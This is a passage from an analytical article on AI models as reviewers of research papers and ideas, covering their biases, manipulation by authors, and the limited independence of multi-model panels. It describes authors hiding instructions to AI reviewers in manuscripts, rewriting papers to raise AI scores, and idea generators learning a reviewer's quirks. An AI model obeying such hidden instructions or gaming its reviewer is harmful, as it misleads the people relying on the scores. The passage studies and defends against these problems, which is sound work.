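| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.52 |
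| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.85 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks the least biased partly because large random variation in its scores adds wins to both columns.

The results fit a penalty for hedging better than they fit the study's conclusion that reviewers reward confident rhetoric. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging words per thousand, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Some of the penalty may be fair, because "the method may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "the method reduces errors". The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency.

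The simplest remedy is again to give all ideas the same template, length and plain style, but someone should check that the rewriting hasn't removed a warning the evidence justifies. Another is to correct the results afterwards, as *OSCAR* does by adding terms for position, length and the judge's own model family to the Bradley–Terry model. But if longer proposals really are better on average, correcting for length can also remove some of their real advantage.

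### Self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. The result is hard to interpret, because a model that writes better summaries than other models should rate its own higher.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which independent judges prefer the model's answer. If a model prefers its own answer in 70% of pairs and the judges prefer it in 60%, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference.

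Even that can overstate the bias. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If the judge picked the substitute just as often, self-preference could not explain why it had picked its own.

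When Llama 3.3 70B had answered a general-knowledge question wrongly, it gave its own answer a 65% chance of being the better one, on average. As a control, it also judged other models' wrong answers and gave those about 42%, so its self-preference was 23 percentage points. The same comparison showed no self-preference on mathematics problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this control.

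That is a large correction, but it doesn't show that current models are nearly free of the bias. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones tended to keep more self-preference after the correction. The tasks also had short answers, while research ideas leave more room for a model's preferences.

A model can favour its own writing without recognising it. Leysen and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model may simply prefer familiar text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes the effect of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had picked a set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its scores, and labelling it as another model's lowered them, whether or not the label was true.

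An owner should therefore remove every mention of which model produced an idea, and use a reviewer from a different developer than the generator. Models from different developers may still share some tastes, and it is unclear how much these favour machine-written work over human work. Leysen and colleagues cite one study in which models rated machine-written papers above human ones. In another, which used real conference reviews, AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers until the researchers accounted for the papers' quality.

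Self-preference matters little when ranking 200 ideas from a single generator, but a great deal when comparing generators. To test for it, the owner can collect pairs of ideas, one from each generator, that experts scored about equally, and show them to a reviewer from each generator's family. If each reviewer prefers its own family's ideas, neither should be used to compare the generators.

### Lenient and harsh reviewers

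Leysen and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence of how differently models use the same scale. In October and November 2026, they collected 23,652 reviews of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions from six AI reviewers. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

The first two columns of results show the ratings when each paper stated that its authors had used no AI. The last two show how the average rating changed when the paper instead stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, or that AI had done everything. Reviewers rated each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of two, without writing a review first.

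| Reviewer | Average rating | Weak accept or higher | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% | −0.14 (not significant) | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.45 |

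None of the six models came close to ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4% from the year before, probably because the form defines "weak accept" only in words, which each model interprets in its own way.

How far a model's scores differ from human scores also depends on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers from one conference 2.43 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored papers from another 0.54 points lower. The models were most generous to weak papers, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct the bias.

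Setting the pass mark by the share of papers to accept, as recommended earlier, works better. Huang and Zhou found that with the pass mark set this way, GPT-4o-mini's paired comparisons lost their advantage over its individual scores. They tested an older model on abstracts alone, but the result suggests that adjusting the pass mark may work as well as a costly tournament when the scores are spread out enough to rank.

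A new pass mark can't change which papers a reviewer ranks highest. Correlations between the rankings of the reviewers in the table ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Suppose two reviewers each accept their top 27.4%, and their scores follow a bell curve. At the lowest correlation, each would accept about 34% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 27% by chance. At the highest, the overlap would be about 60%.

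Repeating the reviews would not remove these disagreements. Jev and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed their rating of an identical paper only 5% to 6% of the time, so each had its own consistent standard. An owner who switches models may get a very different shortlist even after correcting for leniency.

### Telling the reviewer that AI did the work

ICLR now requires every submission to state how its authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues replaced only that statement, so any change in the rating beyond chance came from the statement. They found no significant effect when the statement described AI help with writing, code or research, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points. When it said that AI had done everything, every reviewer gave a lower rating.

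Small penalties can still change decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and had one accepted paper at a time disclose that an AI agent ran the experiments. For reviewers with a significant penalty, the disclosure raised the share of these papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with reviewing them again without the disclosure.

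The extra rejections came to 13 points when the simulation used Jev's single most likely rating, and 77 points when it used the probability-weighted average of Jev's possible ratings. The average takes many more values, so it leaves many papers just above the cutoff, where a small drop is enough to reject them. An owner should therefore test a reviewer with the exact rule that will turn its scores into decisions.

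The reviewers had the same evidence each time but lowered the score without checking anything further. Some doubt about experiments run by an AI agent may be reasonable, but a better use of the statement would be to decide which code and data to inspect.

The results may depend on the wording, because the study used only one statement for each level of AI use. The statement about agents was blunter than most real statements, and the one about AI doing everything also left out the usual sentence in which authors take responsibility. The language models ran at low reasoning effort, and none came from OpenAI.

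A conference can avoid the penalty by collecting the statement without showing it to the reviewer, although other parts of a paper may still reveal how the authors used AI. When all 200 ideas come from one generator, the label adds no information, so the owner should leave it out.

### Author names and institutions

Papers from famous universities may be better on average, and a model can learn that association from its training data. It may then apply the association to a paper it should judge on its contents. Changing only the authors' affiliations tests for this bias.

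Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which models rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, and one audit that found no such effect. This evidence supports testing for the bias but not assuming every reviewer has it.

The obvious remedy is to remove the authors' names and anything else in the paper that identifies them. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, removed names, email addresses and all links, because code repositories often identify their owners. They also turned off web search so the models could not look up the paper. A model may still recognise a well-known project from its description or citations.

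A reviewer needs search to judge novelty. If search is turned off, a separate run can search the literature and give the reviewer only the closest papers, without their authors' names.

Machine-generated ideas have no university affiliation, but they may be labeled with a model's name. In one experiment that Leysen and colleagues describe, naming Claude as the author of a text raised its score and naming Gemini lowered it, regardless of which model had written the text.

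### Criticism drawn from the appendix

Ghosh and colleagues studied which parts of a paper attract criticism from model reviewers. They took 200 papers from each of four recent conferences, all with appendices of at least 15 pages, and had four recent models review them: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5. On the ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. The older GPT-5 stayed below 30%.

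Only 14% of the models' criticisms relied on the appendix alone. Another 48% drew on both the appendix and the main text, often by comparing a claim in the main text with a detail in the appendix. Such comparisons can expose serious problems, but the study didn't check which criticisms were right. The appendices were also longer than the main text, so a reader who paid equal attention to every page would have drawn on them about as often.

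The content of the criticisms is stronger evidence of a problem. Only 1.4% of those involving the appendix addressed the paper's core idea. Most concerned technical details or asked for more experiments and statistical checks, and a long list of such minor complaints can make a strong paper look weak even when each one is valid. The figure for human reviewers was only slightly higher, at 1.7%, but they drew far fewer of their criticisms from the appendix.

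Human reviews may be changing as well. The share of their criticisms involving the appendix rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Reviewers copying points from a model could explain this rise, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The study didn't move any material, so it can't show whether a model gives a detail too much weight because of where it appears. An owner can test this by planting the same minor error in the main text of some papers and in the appendix of others, then comparing the scores. Requiring the reviewer to name the main claim that would fail if each criticism were correct should also help. Criticisms that threaten no main claim can go in a separate list that doesn't affect the score. A person should still skim that list, because the reviewer may misjudge which details matter.

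### Writing aimed at the reviewer

Authors who know that a model will review their work can tailor their writing to it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers would give 60 ICLR 2026 papers higher scores after models rewrote them. The test covered 24 combinations of two rewriting models, four prompts and three reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. A rise of that size would be hard to tell from chance on a single paper, but it would help many papers just below a pass mark.

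Baumann and colleagues call the practice "paper laundering", because the rewriting added no experiments. Most changes were to style, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support. The rewriting model also received the first AI review, so it could address the criticisms. Some edits may have made a paper clearer, which could justify a slightly higher score. Having experts score both versions blind would show how much of the rise was undeserved.

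The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits self-preference because GPT models did the rewriting. But all three reviewers raised scores more often than they lowered them. The same rewriting worked on models from two companies, whereas a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next. The rewriting also made the papers more alike, increasing the average embedding similarity of their abstracts and introductions by 6.5%.

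Conferences can't easily forbid this, since most allow authors to use AI for editing. An owner can limit the gain by rewriting every submission in one style before review, but that won't remove unsupported claims. Checking each claim against the reported results is a better defence against those.

Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts, where human readers won't see them. ICLR 2026 classed this as research misconduct. Li and colleagues found that simple hidden instructions could raise low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, although some model families were much less vulnerable than others. The instructions can work because the model receives the paper and its owner's instructions as text in the same input, and may not keep them apart.

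One defence against hidden instructions is to compare the text the software extracts with what a person can see on the page, and send any mismatch to a person before the review starts. This comparison can't catch visible persuasion, such as an abstract that calls its own results a breakthrough. The owner should also test the reviewer on files with harmless planted instructions, though passing shows only that the reviewer resists instructions like those in the test.

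Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test model reviewers for vulnerability to manipulation before using them, and to publish the prompts and model versions. Publishing these would let outsiders look for biases, but it would also let authors test their papers on the same reviewer before submitting. A conference could publish the prompts after making its decisions, or keep some checks private.

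### Generators that learn what the reviewer likes

A system that produces ideas can adapt to its reviewer without any author trying to cheat. Suppose an idea's score is its merit plus a bonus the reviewer gives for ambitious phrasing. Across the 200 ideas, merit and the bonus vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The ten highest-scoring ideas will be about 2.9 points above average, but only about half of that lead will come from merit, and the rest will come from phrasing.

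Training a generator to earn high scores adds to the problem, because it makes the generator more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Adopting phrasing that the reviewer scores highly is easier than finding a better idea, so the generator is likely to learn the phrasing first. If every idea gains a point this way, the average score rises but the research is no better. A developer who tracks progress by the reviewer's scores, as the AI Scientist's developers do, could mistake the higher scores for better research.

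Systems that don't retrain the generator, such as Co-Scientist, face the same pressure, because criticism carried over to the next round can spread a reviewer's quirks.

The most practical safeguard is a second reviewer, from another developer and with a different prompt, whose scores the generator never receives. The owner has both reviewers score a sample of ideas from each round. If the first reviewer's average rises from 5 to 7 while the second's stays at 5, the generator has probably learned to raise the first reviewer's scores without improving the ideas. If both averages rise, the ideas may be better, or the reviewers may share a bias. A shared bias is plausible because Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

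An owner can also test a reviewer with deliberately weak ideas. Wang and colleagues mixed eight proposals from a crude template into one of their tests, and the judge preferred the real proposal every time. It also always preferred a sound proposal to a copy with one obvious defect. An owner can repeat such tests after each round, with defects written in the style that currently scores best. If the reviewer starts to prefer the defective versions, the owner should stop using it to guide the generator.

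Neither check can detect a preference that both reviewers share and that none of the planted defects exploits. To detect one, the owner needs experts to score a few ideas from every round without knowing which round each came from, and eventually needs to try some of the ideas. If the model's scores keep rising while the experts' scores don't, the owner should go back to an earlier version of the generator rather than only replace the reviewer, because the old reviewer has already shaped the current generator's ideas.

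## How much a panel adds to one reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. How much the models' mistakes differ also determines how much an owner gains by using three, five or nine models instead of one.

### The case for a majority vote

The usual argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three reviewers each judge 70% of ideas correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's mistake on an idea doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about it. The majority is then right about 78.4% of ideas, because all three reviewers are right about 34.3% (0.7³) and exactly two are right about 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Adding more reviewers raises the figure towards 100%.

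The theorem only helps where each reviewer is right more than half the time. In the soundness test by Ho and colleagues, the average model approved 92% of sound plans but rejected only 26% of flawed ones. A majority vote of three independent reviewers with those error rates would be even more lenient, approving 98% of sound plans and rejecting just 17% of flawed ones.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose the reviewers behave as a single reviewer on 39.1% of ideas and judge the rest independently. Each is still right 70% of the time.

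| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, errors partly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88.3% |

When reviewers share some of their errors, the gain from using nine reviewers instead of one falls from 20 points to 12. Other patterns of shared error can shrink the gain further, because a majority vote fails whenever more than half the reviewers are wrong about the same idea.

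### The effective number of reviewers

The effective number of reviewers is how many fully independent reviewers would carry as much information as the panel does. It is easiest to derive for scores. Suppose *k* reviewers score an idea, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

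(*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ²) / *k*² = σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For *n* independent reviewers, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Nine reviewers count as nine if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.391, three reviewers count as 1.68, five as 1.95 and nine as 2.18. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with this *r* never counts as more than about 2.6 reviewers, however large it is.

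The typical error in a panel's average score falls with the square root of *n*, the number of independent reviewers. Nine independent reviewers would cut the error of a single reviewer by two-thirds, while nine reviewers equivalent to 2.18 independent ones cut it by about a third.

The formula uses the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent reviewers will give similar scores because both recognise good ideas, and that agreement does no harm. So an owner can't calculate *n* from agreement alone and needs a reference standard to find the errors. The formula also ignores any bias that is the same for every idea, so *r* doesn't change if all nine reviewers add two points to everything.

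### Nine models worth about two

The value of 0.391 was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a related dataset, the models chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items with 100 human labels per item, and the most common human label counted as correct.

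Kohli then simulated how accurate the majority would have been if each model had kept its own error rates but voted independently. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Best single model | Panel of nine | Panel if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
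| Best explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three inference datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting and never meaningfully beat its best member. More elaborate ways of counting the votes hardly helped, and the best stable one closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

A unanimous vote was also weaker evidence than it appeared. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

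Kohli identified the best model from the same labels used to score the panel. An owner without labels wouldn't know which model to choose, and the best one varies by dataset. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI. Picking one of the nine models at random for MNLI would have given 67.5% accuracy on average, so the panel's 72.0% was a real gain over an uninformed choice.

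Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on these items. The comparison favours people, because the correct answer is defined as the one most people gave.

These tasks all differ from idea review because the items are short, they have a fixed set of answers, and the models don't have to search the literature or weigh an experiment plan. The study is good evidence that models from different companies can share most of their mistakes, but the figure of 2.18 may not hold for research ideas.

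### Eight reviewers of real papers

The closest test so far is *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), in which up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held from 2021 to 2025. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists the families as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The researchers compared the results with the human judgments on record for each paper.

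A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

If a model's error is about as large as a person's, these figures imply that the errors of two models correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, depending on which ends of the two ranges apply. This calculation is only approximate, but the result is similar to Kohli's average of 0.391 for the first dataset, even though the two tasks are very different.

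A panel worth 2.4 to 3.0 people is still useful. Conferences usually assign three or four reviewers to a paper, and eight model reviews cost a few dollars. An owner who can't afford several experts for each of 200 ideas might gladly use a panel instead, but treating eight matching verdicts as eight confirmations would be a mistake.

The comparison also uses human scores as the standard, so a model's lower score would count as an error even if the model had found a real flaw that the human reviewers missed.

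### Collecting criticisms instead of scores

Averaging makes sense for scores, but one valid objection can justify rejecting an idea even if the other reviewers miss it. A panel that makes the score only slightly more accurate might still add useful criticisms.

The evidence on how much a panel adds is mixed. Even with their reviews pooled, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In the earlier study of *Nature*-family papers, one model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points. If eight models each found 27% independently, together they would miss only 8% (0.73⁸). The comparison is loose because the two studies used different papers and matching methods, but the gap is far too large for the models to be finding weaknesses independently. Models in general seem to miss some of the same weaknesses.

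That figure doesn't capture everything a panel contributes. As Newsroom America notes, the main measure gives no credit for concerns that only the models raised, many of which could be valid. The grading was also automated, with checks against human annotations.

Model reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found this in reviews of *Nature*-family papers, and Baumann and colleagues, who studied ICLR 2026 reviews, call it a "hivemind effect".

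Real conference reviews show signs of the same thing. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a model to extract and match the separate problems in each review. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46 on average. Reviews also grew slightly longer, so the share of a third review's points that were new fell from 85% to 75%.

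Part of the rise in overlap is associated with AI use. In 2026 and 2027, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. The detector also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished, so a flag doesn't show who thought of the criticism. Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector may have missed some AI use, or the rise may have another cause.

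Even in 2027, three-quarters of the points in a third review were new. That is a reason to keep collecting criticisms after the average score has stopped improving, provided someone checks which are right. The owner of a model panel should count how many new and valid objections each extra reviewer adds on a sample of ideas, and stop adding reviewers when that number no longer justifies the time spent reading their reviews.

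### Beating the average member or the best one

An early study seems to contradict Kohli. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues (2024) had three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, decide by majority vote whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. They gave GPT-4, a much larger model, the same task. The panel agreed with human verdicts better than GPT-4 did and cost less than a seventh as much.

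| Questions from | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

GPT-4 did poorly on Natural Questions partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5. Much of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 therefore came from the original prompt.

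Kohli attributes the conflict to the earlier study's comparing the panel with the average judge. That isn't quite right, because that study's main comparison was with GPT-4, and the panel also narrowly beat its best member on two of these three datasets. But Kohli is right to distinguish the average judge from the best one. The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset, while its margin over the best member ranged from −0.006 to 0.014.

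When a panel averages its reviewers' scores, the mean squared error of the result is never higher than the average of the individual reviewers' mean squared errors, and it is lower whenever the reviewers disagree. The averaged score can still be less accurate than the best reviewer's score.

Two reviewers show why. Suppose the better one's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's have a standard deviation of *s*. The average of their scores has an error variance of

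(1 + *s*² + 2*rs*) / 4,

which is below 1 only if *s*² + 2*rs* is below 3. With independent errors, the second reviewer helps as long as its typical error is no more than 73% larger than the first one's. If *r* is 0.391, the limit drops to 38%, and if *r* is 0.8, it drops to 11%. When reviewers share most of their mistakes, a somewhat weaker colleague brings little new information and adds its own errors.

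This fits both studies. The three small models were about equally accurate, which is when pooling works best. But on SNLI, the best of Kohli's nine models was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, so the majority was outvoting its strongest member. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other models also raised it.

### More runs or more models

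A panel can be one model run several times or several different models. Repeated runs of one model mainly reduce the random part of its error. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of ICLR papers in which even the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

Repetition can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the two kinds of error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

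error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on that question + the random error of that run.

Averaging many runs shrinks only the last part. The errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.906 across questions, so 30 runs were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Averaging up to 30 runs reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single run. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

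Using different models helped only slightly more. The errors of answers from different models correlated at 0.591, which would make 30 such answers worth 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with repeated runs of each of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than repeated runs of its best model.

These were small models answering questions very different from idea review, and they were wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions. A strong reviewer may have less persistent error, in which case repetition could remove a larger share of its total error. The same logic applies to paper scores, and rough numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a reviewer's persistent error on a given idea has a standard deviation of 1 point, and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, about what Macharla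 Vasu and colleagues measured for the steadier models. Suppose also that the persistent errors of different models correlate at 0.4.

| Reviews of each idea | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 1.12 points |
| Three runs of one model | 1.04 points |
| Unlimited runs of one model | 1.00 points |
| One run of each of three models | 0.83 points |

Running three models once each does better here than running one model any number of times. This result depends on the three being about equally good. If one model is clearly the best, a few runs of it may beat a mixed panel.

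Asking one model to play several roles, such as theorist and experimentalist, falls in between. In the estimation study, assigning each run a different method slightly improved the team's answers, but not significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Roles may still bring out different criticisms, but an owner shouldn't count them as separate reviewers without testing them.

### What discussion and other remedies do

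Letting model reviewers discuss a paper before deciding, as human reviewers often do, may not correct the errors they share. Wei and colleagues followed their panels through the authors' rebuttal, a discussion and the area chair's decision. The reviewers moved together at these stages, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to human ratings.

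The estimation study found nearly the same thing. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93%, but the usual error on each question barely changed. Accuracy improved slightly, but it improved at least as much when the models revised their answers alone.

Suppose an idea deserves a 4 and three reviewers give it 5, 6 and 8. After a discussion, they all settle on 6. The average has barely moved and is still two points too high, but the disagreement that could have prompted a closer look is gone. As with experts' scores, the owner should keep the verdicts from before the discussion. A discussion can still be worthwhile if a reviewer produces something others can check, such as an earlier paper or a failed calculation.

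A further step is to have a model read the reviews and decide whether to accept the paper. In the conference study, nine models did this separately. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read model reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine chose to accept after reading the model reviews, but most chose to reject after reading the human reviews.

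Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews. It matters more to an owner that nine deciders can unanimously reach the opposite verdict, and that adding deciders gives no protection when they all read the same misleading reviews.

Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though some may have done one without the other. For example, reviewers told not to conform might well disagree more, but random disagreement doesn't make their average more accurate.

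Kohli's simpler changes also failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In each test, however, all nine models received the same altered prompt, so the study doesn't show what would happen if each reviewer had a different prompt.

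### Why models make the same mistakes

Models make the same errors partly because they have common origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a harder set with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size.

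Using models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family lowered the effective number of independent reviewers to 1.93.

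Models from different companies are probably similar partly because they are trained on much the same internet text and with similar methods of training on human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes both reasons, along with similar architecture, to explain why the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

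Shared instructions may also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded items on which a different kind of model had made confident mistakes. They repeated those mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected. One suggested reason is that every judge reads the same rubric. If its wording clearly points to one answer, they may all give that answer even when the human label differs. For instance, a rubric that equates novelty with unusual combinations could lead every reviewer to overrate the same ideas.

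Part of the measured correlation can come from the reference standard instead of the models. An error is the model's score minus the standard, so any mistake in the standard appears in every model's error. If the standard is one expert whose scores are as noisy as the models', two models with independent errors will seem to have errors that correlate at 0.5. If the standard is the average of three such experts, scoring independently, the correlation falls to 0.25. Forecasts have the same problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Kohli's 100 labels per item largely avoid this noise.

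### Whether stronger models are more alike

In the comparison of 350 models, more accurate pairs also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they judged that difficulty wasn't an important part of the explanation.

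They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If all the reviewers on a panel resemble the generator, they could therefore all approve its bad ideas. The owner should compare each reviewer's mistakes with the generator's as well as with the other reviewers'.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the evidence of excess similarity. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their results will match even if the models are unrelated. When Jo and colleagues allowed each question its own difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports a similar result. A measure of agreement was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the typical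 correlation remaining after it was −0.018. A small positive correlation between model families remained in a later test of ten models.

The adjustment has a weakness, which Jo and colleagues demonstrate themselves. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look difficult, and the adjustment will remove the similarity it should measure. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, but their similarity reappeared as other models were added. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

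Whether an idea is hard for everyone to judge or only for models makes little difference to how much a panel adds. If five reviewers all misjudge the idea, their average is wrong either way. But the remedy depends on the cause. The owner of an idea that is hard for everyone needs better evidence, such as a small pilot experiment, while a human expert can help if only models misjudge it.

Kohli's data offer some evidence that models share blind spots that people don't have. On 179 MNLI items that were easy for people, with at least 80% agreeing, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent models. In the conference study, models' errors were also more correlated than people's on the same papers.

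Stronger models therefore probably make more similar errors, though this is not settled. A panel of stronger models can still be more accurate, even if its effective number of reviewers is lower. Suppose an older panel is worth 2.5 independent reviewers whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a newer one is worth 1.5 reviewers whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. The error in the panel's average score then has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points for the older panel and 0.57 for the newer one. But a second opinion adds less in the newer panel, because the whole panel more often shares the mistakes that remain.

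### Measuring a panel before relying on it

An owner can estimate what a panel adds using ideas that several experts have already scored separately:

1. Have each candidate model score the ideas in fresh runs, without access to the other reviewers' verdicts.
2. Subtract the experts' average from each model's scores to get its errors.
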